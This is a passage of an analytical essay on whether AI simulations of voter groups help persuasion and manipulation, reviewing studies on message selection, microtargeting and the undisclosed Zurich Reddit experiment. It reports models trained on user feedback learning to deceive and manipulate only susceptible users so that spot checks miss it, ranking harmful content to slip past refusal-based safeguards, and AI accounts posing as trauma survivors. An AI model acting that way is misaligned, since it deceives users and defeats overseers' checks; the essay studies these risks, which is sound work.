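|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 points | 6 points | 14 points |
| B | 5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| C | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |

This simulation ranks the messages perfectly for each party, so it would score very well on separate checks for Democrats and Republicans. But it makes the same prediction for both parties, so it contains no information about how they differ. A model that ignored the persona could pass the same checks, as long as real groups react in much the same way.

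The low correlations are partly due to noise in the human data. An average experiment in the working paper had about 1,500 participants. If half of them saw a message and support was near 50%, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Splitting the sample into two equal groups and comparing their effects doubles that to about 5.2 points, so a real difference of 3 or 4 points would usually be too small to detect. The adjustment is meant to correct for this noise, but the adjusted figures are also uncertain when most of the measured variation is noise. The range of 0.17 to 0.55 is too wide to show whether GPT-4 predicted group differences only slightly or fairly well.

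*The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. Differences in how groups respond to the same message are one kind of interaction.

The GPT-4 study is therefore good evidence that a model can help choose one message for everybody. It offers much less support for the fear that simulating Black Republicans or women over 65 would reveal what works on them in particular, because tailoring depends on group-specific effects, which GPT-4 predicted worst.

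### The test of harmful content

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested a misuse of their own method: whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. As Bickley describes the result, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help identify the most effective ones in an existing collection. The test covered only selection, and someone would still have to get the content in front of people.

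Safeguards that only block requests to write harmful material leave a gap. Bickley suggests that systems may also need protection against attempts to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion. Such attempts are harder to block than requests to write propaganda, because a health agency deciding which rumour to rebut first would ask the same question as the people spreading the rumours. Open-weight models also predicted effects well, so a filter on a commercial service would stop only the people who use that service.

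### More realistic answers, no better predictions of effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that simulate opinions accurately also simulate the effects of messages accurately. If so, every improvement in survey simulation would also improve the choice of messages. They used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries that tested 11 interventions intended to strengthen concern about climate change. Three small models simulated every participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act. Li and Ji then compared the simulated answers with the real answers, and the effects calculated from those same simulated answers with the real effects.

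The models predicted individual answers almost as well as two standard regression methods fitted to human data, with average errors of 24.3 to 26.1 points compared with 23.0 and 23.7. Their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large as those of the regression methods, at 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so the models predicted the effects hardly any better in countries where they simulated individual answers well.

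Trying to make the answers more realistic could even make the predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. That prompt, which showed the model examples from similar respondents, worsened the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a psychological theory about values and norms, improved the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations but did not consistently make the answers more realistic.

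The models did worst on action, the only outcome that required participants to do something. Among real people, belief in climate change had a correlation of just 0.11 with action. Among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.39, and the theory-based prompt raised it to 0.75. The model's predictions seem to rest on the assumption that people act on what they believe. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force. Reversing the one about the scientific consensus on climate change lowered its predicted effect on belief by about 4.5 points, as it should. The predicted effects on action changed in ways that made little sense. Removing the same intervention's persuasive force raised its predicted effect on action by about 3.5 points.

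Li and Ji used cheap models that were already old in 2026, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about the best current models. The separation between accuracy in predicting answers and accuracy in predicting effects is harder to dismiss, since it also appeared in two further experiments covering 12 and 27 countries. Making simulated voters more accurate for polling therefore does not necessarily make them more useful for propaganda.

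### Forecasts without simulated people

A model can also predict an experiment's result directly, without simulating the participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the results. All the results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its average error was 0.098 standard deviations, compared with 0.122 for a forecast that always used the average effect in the other papers. The median errors were 0.053 for the model and 0.082 for the comparison forecast.

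The three newest models largely avoided the exaggeration seen with GPT-4. When their forecast was higher by 1, the measured effect was higher by 0.86 to 0.90 on average, compared with 0.5 for a forecaster who doubled every effect. The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. When asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, five of the six gave ranges that contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges were less accurate. On the 21 newest papers, the average squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.023 for GPT-5.5, but only slightly further, to 0.021, for GPT-6 Astra.

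Most of these studies were randomised trials of economic interventions, so the results may not carry over to political messages. Vivalt also did not compare direct forecasts with simulated respondents on the same studies, which would show whether the personas improve the forecasts. A test on headlines included that comparison.

### What readers actually click

Between 2013 and 2015, the American website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors and recorded how many clicked. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, used these records to compare two kinds of simulated reader: a panel of ten personas inspired by the demographics of American social media users in that period, and a generic reader with no traits. Maiorano used two models and, with each, collected 30 ratings per headline from the panel and 30 from the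 generic reader, on tests in which one headline had clearly beaten all the others.

| Model | Best headline found by persona panel | Best headline found by generic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

The panel's overall rankings had a rank correlation of only about 0.08 with the real ones, compared with about 0.34 for the generic reader's. In a larger set of 399 tests, the panel picked the best headline 34.6% of the time and the generic reader 49.2%, while picking at random would have found it 30.4% of the time.

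This result comes from only one panel on one website, and Upworthy's random assignment was faulty for part of the period. Excluding those months reduced the generic reader's lead with Gemini from 16 to 11 points. On Reddit titles, the panel beat the generic reader, 40.3% to 30.2%, but that comparison used votes on reposted images, which also depend on when a post appears and how visible it is. Maiorano, who has a commercial interest in software that simulates readers, did not establish why the personas made predictions worse. Exaggerated differences between the personas may have obscured the model's general knowledge of headlines, but the experiment cannot rule out other explanations.

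Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained models on click data from pairs of Upworthy headlines. The headlines in each pair were for the same article and had clearly different click rates. The researchers trained the models on tests from before October 2014, then used them to predict which headline had the higher click rate in 2,892 later pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

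| Method | Winner picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Open model with 8 billion parameters, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on clicks | About 75% |
| Open model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 86.5% to 87.4% |

A tiny model trained on clicks beat one of the most capable models in the world, which had only been told what to predict. This is partly because the smaller models, when prompted, picked headlines that people don't click. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose at Upworthy, but the 8-billion-parameter model was biased towards them when it hadn't been trained on clicks. Opus 5.5 predicted that they would do worse, but by less than half the actual margin. On a subset of 600 pairs, a mixture of eight personas did about as well as asking Opus directly.

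None of the trained headline models used any information about who the readers were. They learned what works on Upworthy's audience as a whole, so the most accurate tool in the comparison did not simulate any group. Someone with a large record of past tests, such as a platform or an advertiser, needs simulated respondents less than someone without one.

Training on behaviour did not help with every task. When predicting likes on 200 new short videos, the trained model was right 78% of the time and an untrained Claude model 58%. When predicting which news story a person would click, knowing that person's past clicks mattered more than training. With this history, both trained and untrained models picked the right story about 38% of the time, compared with about 22% by chance. Predictions of how long people would watch a video were barely better than guessing. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve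 modest but genuine prediction* reports similarly modest success at predicting reactions to posts, and according to Jung and An, such agents did worse than a simple classifier based on word counts.

Jung and An also cite a study in which unadjusted model predictions captured only 39% of an effect in the Upworthy data. But in survey experiments, GPT-4 predicted effects twice as large as the real ones, so no single correction would work everywhere.

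Clicks are also a poor measure of persuasion. A reader may click on a headline out of annoyance and leave the article more convinced of the opposite view. Click data is plentiful because websites record it automatically, but measuring persuasion requires an experiment that asks people what they think afterwards. The nearest equivalent to click data for persuasion is SocSci210, the collection of answers from 210 experiments. According to *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, training on it made simulated answers in new experiments more realistic. Given Li and Ji's results, it can't be assumed that the predicted effects also improved.

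### Training a model against simulated users

A developer can also train a model against simulated users, rewarding it when they approve of its replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used this method to study a risk that developers would face if they trained their products on real users' thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

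Simple arithmetic explains why training can produce such selective behaviour. Suppose an honest reply earns a reward of 0.5 from any user, while a manipulative one earns 1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. With 2% susceptible users, a model that is always honest earns 0.50 on average and one that always manipulates earns −0.96. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users earns

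$$0.98\times0.5+0.02\times1=0.51$$

That is the best strategy, but its average reward is almost the same as the honest model's, and a developer who checks a random sample of conversations will find 98% of them fine.

The model inferred from the interaction which users it could manipulate, without needing a group label. This suggests that demographic fidelity is not the main concern when a system talks with people one at a time. However, Williams and Carroll's users were susceptible because the simulation made them so. The experiment shows what this kind of training does when users have a weakness to exploit, but a strategy learned on simulated users may not work on real people who lack that weakness.

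Later work has moved towards more lifelike simulated users. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to write as human users do in chats and on Reddit. In the same settings, GPT-5 tends to write long replies that sound like an assistant. The paper proposes studying whether such simulated users could help make assistants more personalised and better at serving people's goals. The set-up would closely resemble Williams and Carroll's, and the outcome would depend on what earns the reward. Even if a simulated user wrote naturally, one that approved of whatever was pleasant to hear would teach an assistant to flatter.

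*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an agent that plays deceptive characters in a game to teach players to resist manipulation. In 95.8% of cases it misled its targets with true statements and selective framing. It shifted behaviour by 7.3 percentage points across 36 behavioural profiles, and by 15.1 points for those who play mainly to explore. The larger figure may mean that some people are much easier to steer than others. But when someone compares many profiles and picks the one with the largest effect, part of its lead will be due to chance.

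### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would compare ways of choosing from the same pool of messages. For each of several dozen topics, researchers would have a simulated audience pick one message, ask the same model to pick one without any personas, have an experienced campaigner pick a third, and draw a fourth at random. They would register all the choices, then randomly assign real people to the messages and measure their views immediately and some weeks later, along with a behavior such as signing a petition. Using many topics keeps one lucky choice from deciding the outcome. The messages can all be truthful, since the test concerns the method of selection.

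Detecting an average difference of 2 points between two of these methods would take about 9,800 people per method when support is near 50%, or about 39,000 in all. At $5 per answer, the first round would cost about $196,000. Detecting a 2-point difference in how two equally large groups react would take four times as many people, which is why existing experiments provide so little evidence about such differences.

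The researchers should also run the simulation with the group labels swapped, so that simulated Democrats choose the message for Republicans and vice versa. If the messages chosen this way worked just as well, the simulation could help identify effective messages without capturing anything useful about the groups. If they worked clearly worse, and the messages chosen with the correct labels beat the campaigner's, that would be the first direct evidence for the warning that faithful simulation helps manipulators.

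## Whether tailoring a message to its audience makes it more persuasive

A campaign could use accurate simulations of subgroups to tailor a message to each group, but this helps only if tailored messages are more persuasive than one good message sent to everyone. In the largest experiment so far, the estimated advantage of tailoring was about half a point on a 100-point scale. Some other experiments found clearer gains, but these often came from something that a simulated subgroup could not provide.

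### The most that tailoring can add

Suppose message A raises support by 5 points in one group and 3 in another of the same size, while message B raises it by 4 points in both. Sending either message to everyone raises support by 4 points on average. A campaign that knows how each group reacts will send A to the first group and B to the second, raising support by 4.5 points on average.

A campaign that relies on a simulation will sometimes choose the worse message. If the simulation picks the better message for each group 60% of the time, the first group moves by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 points on average and the second by 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 points, for an overall average of 4.1.

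| How often the simulation picks the better message | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 4.0 points |
| 60% | 4.1 points |
| 80% | 4.3 points |
| 100% | 4.5 points |

Raising the simulation's accuracy from 60% to 80% therefore adds 0.2 points. Tailoring with a simulation that is wrong more often than right is worse than not tailoring.

In general, if $\tau_{mg}$ is the effect of message *m* on group *g*, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the audience, perfect tailoring adds

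$$\sum_g w_g \max_m \tau_{mg}\;-\;\max_m \sum_g w_g\,\tau_{mg}$$

The first term gives every group its own best message, and the second gives everyone the message that is best on average.

A larger pool of messages adds little to the advantage of tailoring, because the best single message improves too. Suppose there are 100 messages with an average effect of 3 points on each of two equal groups. The messages vary in how well they work on everyone, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and in how well they suit each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best single message then gains about 5.66 points and perfect tailoring about 5.80, a difference of about 0.14 points. If the group-specific part varied as much as the shared part, tailoring would add about half a point. Experiments rarely find that a message's effect differs between groups, so the smaller difference is probably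 closer to the truth.

### Experiments with little or no gain

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that put each person's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompt, so that it could write them a tailored message on the spot. Their preregistered experiment covered four political issues and 8,587 people. GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but the tailored and untailored ones did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

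According to a comment on the study quoted in a University of Oxford article (2024), even the leading models of the time could not always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups, "a capability which would seem necessary for accurate microtargeting". If this limitation explains the result, better simulation could change it. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had not shown tailoring to be ineffective. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and they thought their result might be a lower bound.

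Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), some of whom also wrote *Out of One, Many*, found a similar result in the United States. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports their two studies on controversial issues. All four kinds of AI persuasion they tested changed attitudes compared with a control group, but neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

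The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

- The prompt included the person's initial rating and their own explanation of it.
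- The researchers fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, explanation and nine further facts, such as age, education and party.
- A second model, trained on real conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, chose the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies. For a random half of people, it also had their personal details.

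Across all three, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Untailored conversations moved people by 8.5 points, so the improvement was about 5%. No single method added more than 1 point.

This result fits the earlier finding of no difference. Hackenburg and Margetts had about a ninth as many participants, so their margin of error would be roughly three times as wide, about 0.6 points. They would probably have missed a gain of 0.4 points.

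The third method is close to what people fear from simulated audiences, because it used a model of how real people react to choose replies for a particular person. Among open models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive. Little of that gain came from knowing who the person was. Poor simulation of opinions can't fully explain why, because the participants had stated their opinions and the models didn't have to guess them. But a model can know a person's opinion without knowing what would change it, so one that predicted individual reactions much better might still gain more from tailoring.

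### Experiments in which tailoring helped

The clearest gains come from matching messages to people's psychology. According to a summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Matz and colleagues (2024) found in four studies that ChatGPT's messages worked better when it fitted them to the recipient's psychological profile. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads were more persuasive when matched to people's personalities. Simchon and colleagues warned of a "manipulation machine" that infers personality from what people read and then writes the ads automatically. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three further studies in which some people saw a pop-up warning alongside such ads. The matched ads kept an advantage even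 with the warning.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in a study by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But GPT-4 may be the better debater even without that information.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) measured how much people gave to charity in response to generic appeals, appeals tailored to their demographic group, and appeals tailored to the wrong group. Appeals tailored to the reader's group raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The paper attributes this difference to the people writing the appeals, who addressed their own group in the second study but had to write for several groups in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both studies.

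This is the best evidence that tailoring works when the persuader knows the group well, and the warnings about faithful simulation depend on that claim. But the explanation came after the results, and the two studies may have differed in other ways. The second result also concerns people who belonged to the group, and there is no evidence yet that a simulation can replace that kind of knowledge. Choosing the wrong approach for a group reduced donations, so a manipulator who cannot check whether a simulation is accurate may be safer with a generic message.

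### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Format | Tailored to | Compared with | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Message | Demographics, politics | Untailored message | None detected |
| Argyle and colleagues (2025) | Message | Traits of the reader | Generic message | None clear |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Conversation | Opinion, reasons, demographics, politics | Untailored conversation | 0.43 points |
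| Matz and colleagues | Message | Psychological profile | Untailored message | Yes |
| Simchon and colleagues | Political ad | Personality | Unmatched ad | Yes |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Demographics | Human debaters | Yes |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* | Charity appeal | Demographic group | Generic appeal | In one of two studies |

Tailoring can seem to work only because of what it is compared with. In the first charity study, appeals tailored to the right group did better than appeals tailored to the wrong group, but no better than generic ones. Comparing only the two tailored versions would have suggested that tailoring works, when bad tailoring had done harm.

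The choice of traits to tailor to probably matters too. Three of the rows that show an advantage involve psychology or a contest with humans, while tailoring to demographics and politics has usually added little over a generic message. Personality varies widely within any demographic group. If matching messages to personality works, a manipulator needs information about individuals, which a more faithful simulation of a group such as women over 65 would not provide. Digital twins might provide it, but they still capture differences between people poorly.

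Researchers have also measured different outcomes. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* reports that Matz and colleagues found people perceive tailored content as more persuasive, but people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which an AI agent's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they donated. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, because a method that changes opinions may not be the one that gets people to act. The small gain in attitudes therefore doesn't rule out a larger one in donations or votes.

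Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and found no difference in persuasiveness between tailored and untailored ones. Tailoring in advance should matter more for a single message than for a conversation, where people explain what they think and raise objections, so the persuader can adapt without a profile. The format therefore explains less than it might seem to about when tailoring works.

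All of this evidence comes from a few experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tailored messages to their recipients.

### What persuades people without a profile

Because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied many things in the same set of experiments, they could compare tailoring with other ways of making an AI more persuasive:

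| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.4 points |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 points |
| GPT-4o conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 points |

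Telling the model to use facts requires no data about anyone, yet it added five times as much persuasion as tailoring did. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two strategies that depend on the audience, appealing to the person's core moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

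When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate. Fact-checking rated 62% as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

A later study pitted AI against skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, they instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. Its lead over human persuaders was:

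- 8.2 points over ordinary people
- 5.6 points over the winners of a persuasion tournament
- 4.6 points over elite debaters, including four world champions
- 5.9 points over professional canvassers

The debaters had three weeks' notice, helped to choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The AI beat them, and still beat them after they had been coached with it. It tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

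Reading the audience does not seem to be the key to persuasion. The canvassers did not do well, even though they had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts were no more successful than those who relied on facts.

In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence. Here too the researchers gave the AI one strategy for everyone, which was to present concrete facts about what a donation achieves. These results also make the debates with GPT-4 weaker evidence for tailoring, because they show that AI can beat strong human persuaders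 without a profile of the other person.

### Small gains and susceptible people

People who see faithful simulation as a hazard can answer that a small average gain adds up over many conversations. A 5% improvement across ten million conversations produces as much total persuasion as half a million additional untailored conversations, at almost no extra expense if the manipulator already has the data.

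The arithmetic is right, but ten million people would first have to talk politics with the manipulator's chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to a debate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

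Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If tailoring improved the covert chatbot's effect by the same 5%, it would add 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000. The experiment covered only one policy, and a covert chatbot might get more chances to persuade on a subject that people bring up more often. Still, the chatbot was limited mainly by how rarely it could make its case, and a better profile of the user does little to change that.

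Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is somewhat reassuring, but an effect of a point or two would be hard to notice in an election, and campaigns have only begun to try the technology. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that American campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

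A more serious objection is that averages can hide a susceptible minority. If tailoring makes a message 8.6 points more persuasive for 5% of people and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.43 points, which is what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found. The average would also be 0.43 points if everyone had the same small gain.

In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined, and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two of 14 traits clearly changed the size of the lead, which was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the statement and among those who knew less about the issue. These results make it less likely that any familiar demographic group is especially vulnerable. However, the study cannot rule out a vulnerable minority spread across those groups,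 and it measured the AI's lead over humans rather than the gain from tailoring.

How much a hidden minority matters depends on the harm. An election depends on vote totals, so a campaign gains no more from moving a few people a long way than from moving many people slightly. A fraudster needs only a few victims, so the average effect is irrelevant to fraud. Most of these experiments also measured persuasion rather than manipulation, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that people often confuse the two. The experiments are therefore good evidence about political campaigning and much weaker evidence about fraud. But a fraudster has to find the susceptible individuals, and a more accurate picture of their demographic group will not identify them. The models that Williams and Carroll trained identified susceptible users through the conversation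 itself.

### Varying only the simulation

None of these experiments varied the accuracy of a simulation while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do that by adapting the earlier test of message selection, using simulated audiences of differing accuracy to choose a message for each group from the same pool. They could create these audiences by training copies of one model on none, a quarter or all of a collection of past experiments. They would then measure how well each copy predicts differences between groups' reactions in experiments not used for training. They would compare the chosen messages with the best single message for everyone.

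A sensible first step is to test the messages on large samples of real people from each group, then give each group the message that worked best on its members. This shows roughly how much perfect tailoring could achieve with those messages. If the gain over the best single message is negligible, no simulation can do much better, and researchers don't need to go on to simulate the groups.

Nobody has settled the matter because the experiments would need so many participants. Judging by the precision that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues achieved, detecting a gain of 0.43 points between two conditions would take about 37,000 people. Detecting half that gain, which might be the difference between a good simulation and a mediocre one, would take about 150,000. Researchers could reduce these numbers by choosing topics on which the first stage had found that groups prefer different messages.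 Results on such topics would overstate the usual benefit of tailoring. But if more accurate simulations failed to choose more persuasive messages even there, simulating subgroups more accurately would be of little use for tailoring.

Each participant should also have several conversations on different topics, some tailored and some not, chosen at random. If tailored messages were consistently more persuasive to the same people, that would reveal a susceptible minority, even if its members shared no demographic trait.

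## Whether a faithful persona makes an impostor more effective

A manipulator can also have a model pose as a member of a group and speak to real people. A single such account only has to seem plausible to its readers. Someone who runs many accounts also needs them to differ from one another as real people do. In a group where 55% agree with a statement, ten randomly chosen members would all agree only about 1 time in 400. Simulated groups tend to be less varied than real ones, so a more faithful simulation might help someone with a hundred accounts more than someone with one. Still, online discussions attract like-minded people, so a run of similar opinions is weak evidence of fraud.

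### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to the author of any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's past activity. The community-style replies came from a model fine-tuned on earlier replies that had earned deltas.

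The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers left out posts that were later deleted and analysed the remaining 478.

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Many of the accounts invented a life story. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder adds doctors, lawyers and veterans. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Far Did They Go?* that 43% of the 1,532 comments they analysed claimed some identity. According to the draft report, no user suggested that AI had written the replies.

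The accounts were persuasive even though they did not write like typical members of the forum. About 75% of their comments cited an outside source, such as a law or a study, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier studies in which most human replies on the forum made no appeal to authority, and those that did relied more on personal experience. Replies from the model trained on the community's own successful comments won about half as many deltas as generic replies.

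This comparison is the closest the experiment came to testing whether sounding like a group makes an impostor more persuasive, and the result suggests that it does not. However, a single fine-tuned model wrote the community-style replies and a mixture of three models wrote the others, so the difference in models may have affected the result. Jaidka and Ahmed also used a language model to classify the comments, and the human comments they used for comparison came from other threads.

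### What the experiment could not show

The personalised replies used traits inferred about the person reading them, so they tested tailoring rather than how faithful the invented persona was. If the 478 posts were split evenly, each condition had about 159, and the gap between personalised and generic replies was about two deltas. The margin of error on that gap is about 8 percentage points, far too wide to detect the small gains from tailoring found in larger experiments.

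The researchers did not assign the invented identities at random, and the public archive does not show which comments belonged to which condition. Nobody can therefore tell whether a story about surviving rape made an argument persuade more people.

The comparison with humans is also imprecise. People choose which posts to answer, and many answer casually, while the AI system wrote 16 drafts for each post and another model picked the best. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. Fewer than 1% of them had a higher success rate than the personalised replies. The advantage remained after they adjusted for how quickly the replies appeared.

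Leaving out deleted posts removed 55% of the sample, which could bias the results if some kinds of reply made people more likely to delete their posts. A delta shows only that someone who had asked for counterarguments publicly rewarded one. The researchers did not check whether the change of mind lasted. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study had no controls for bots or trolls, so some of the users counted as persuaded may have been bots.

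### The aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators complained to the university and told their users in late April. They objected that nobody had agreed to take part. They also said that the researchers had replaced the values-based arguments the ethics committee had approved with personalised ones, without consulting the committee again. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving its users.

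The ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first the university defended publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. It now plans stricter reviews and wants to consult online communities before such experiments. Reddit banned the accounts, and its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

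Responsibility for the study remained in dispute. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that, according to the university, the lead researcher had left before the study began, so the researchers were responsible. The researchers later issued a full apology. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned that profiling the users might have broken the law.

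In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are talking with humans on the forum. This loss of trust does not depend on how accurately the accounts portrayed anyone, because even a crude impostor gives people a reason to doubt a real rape survivor.

Reddit was better than its readers at detecting the accounts. According to a 404 Media report republished by Administrata, automated spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts. Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public. Spam filters usually look for suspicious account behaviour, so a more convincing life story would probably not have helped the accounts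 evade them.

### Imitating one particular user

Impersonating a real person should require more fidelity than inventing one. An experiment by Schwager and colleagues on predicting people's replies gives some idea of how much more. They compared the benefit of giving a model a user's past replies with the benefit of giving it a written description of the user's background, language, beliefs and behaviour. The table shows how much the model's English replies differed in meaning from the users' real ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

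| What the model had about the user | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Description | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

The model imitated a person's writing much better from their past replies than from a description of them, especially before fine-tuning. With only a description and without fine-tuning, it wrote replies nearly five times too long. Most personas in survey research are descriptions, so they are a poor basis for imitating how a person writes.

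Fine-tuning mainly trained the model to reply as people on the platform generally do. It reduced the distance by 0.197 even without information about the user, and adding both kinds of user information reduced it by only another 0.021. The general skill is enough for someone inventing a persona, but impersonating a real person also requires imitating how that particular person replies, which these small models have so far shown little ability to do.

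The benefit of fine-tuning also depended on the language. The match in meaning barely changed in German and became slightly worse in Luxembourgish.

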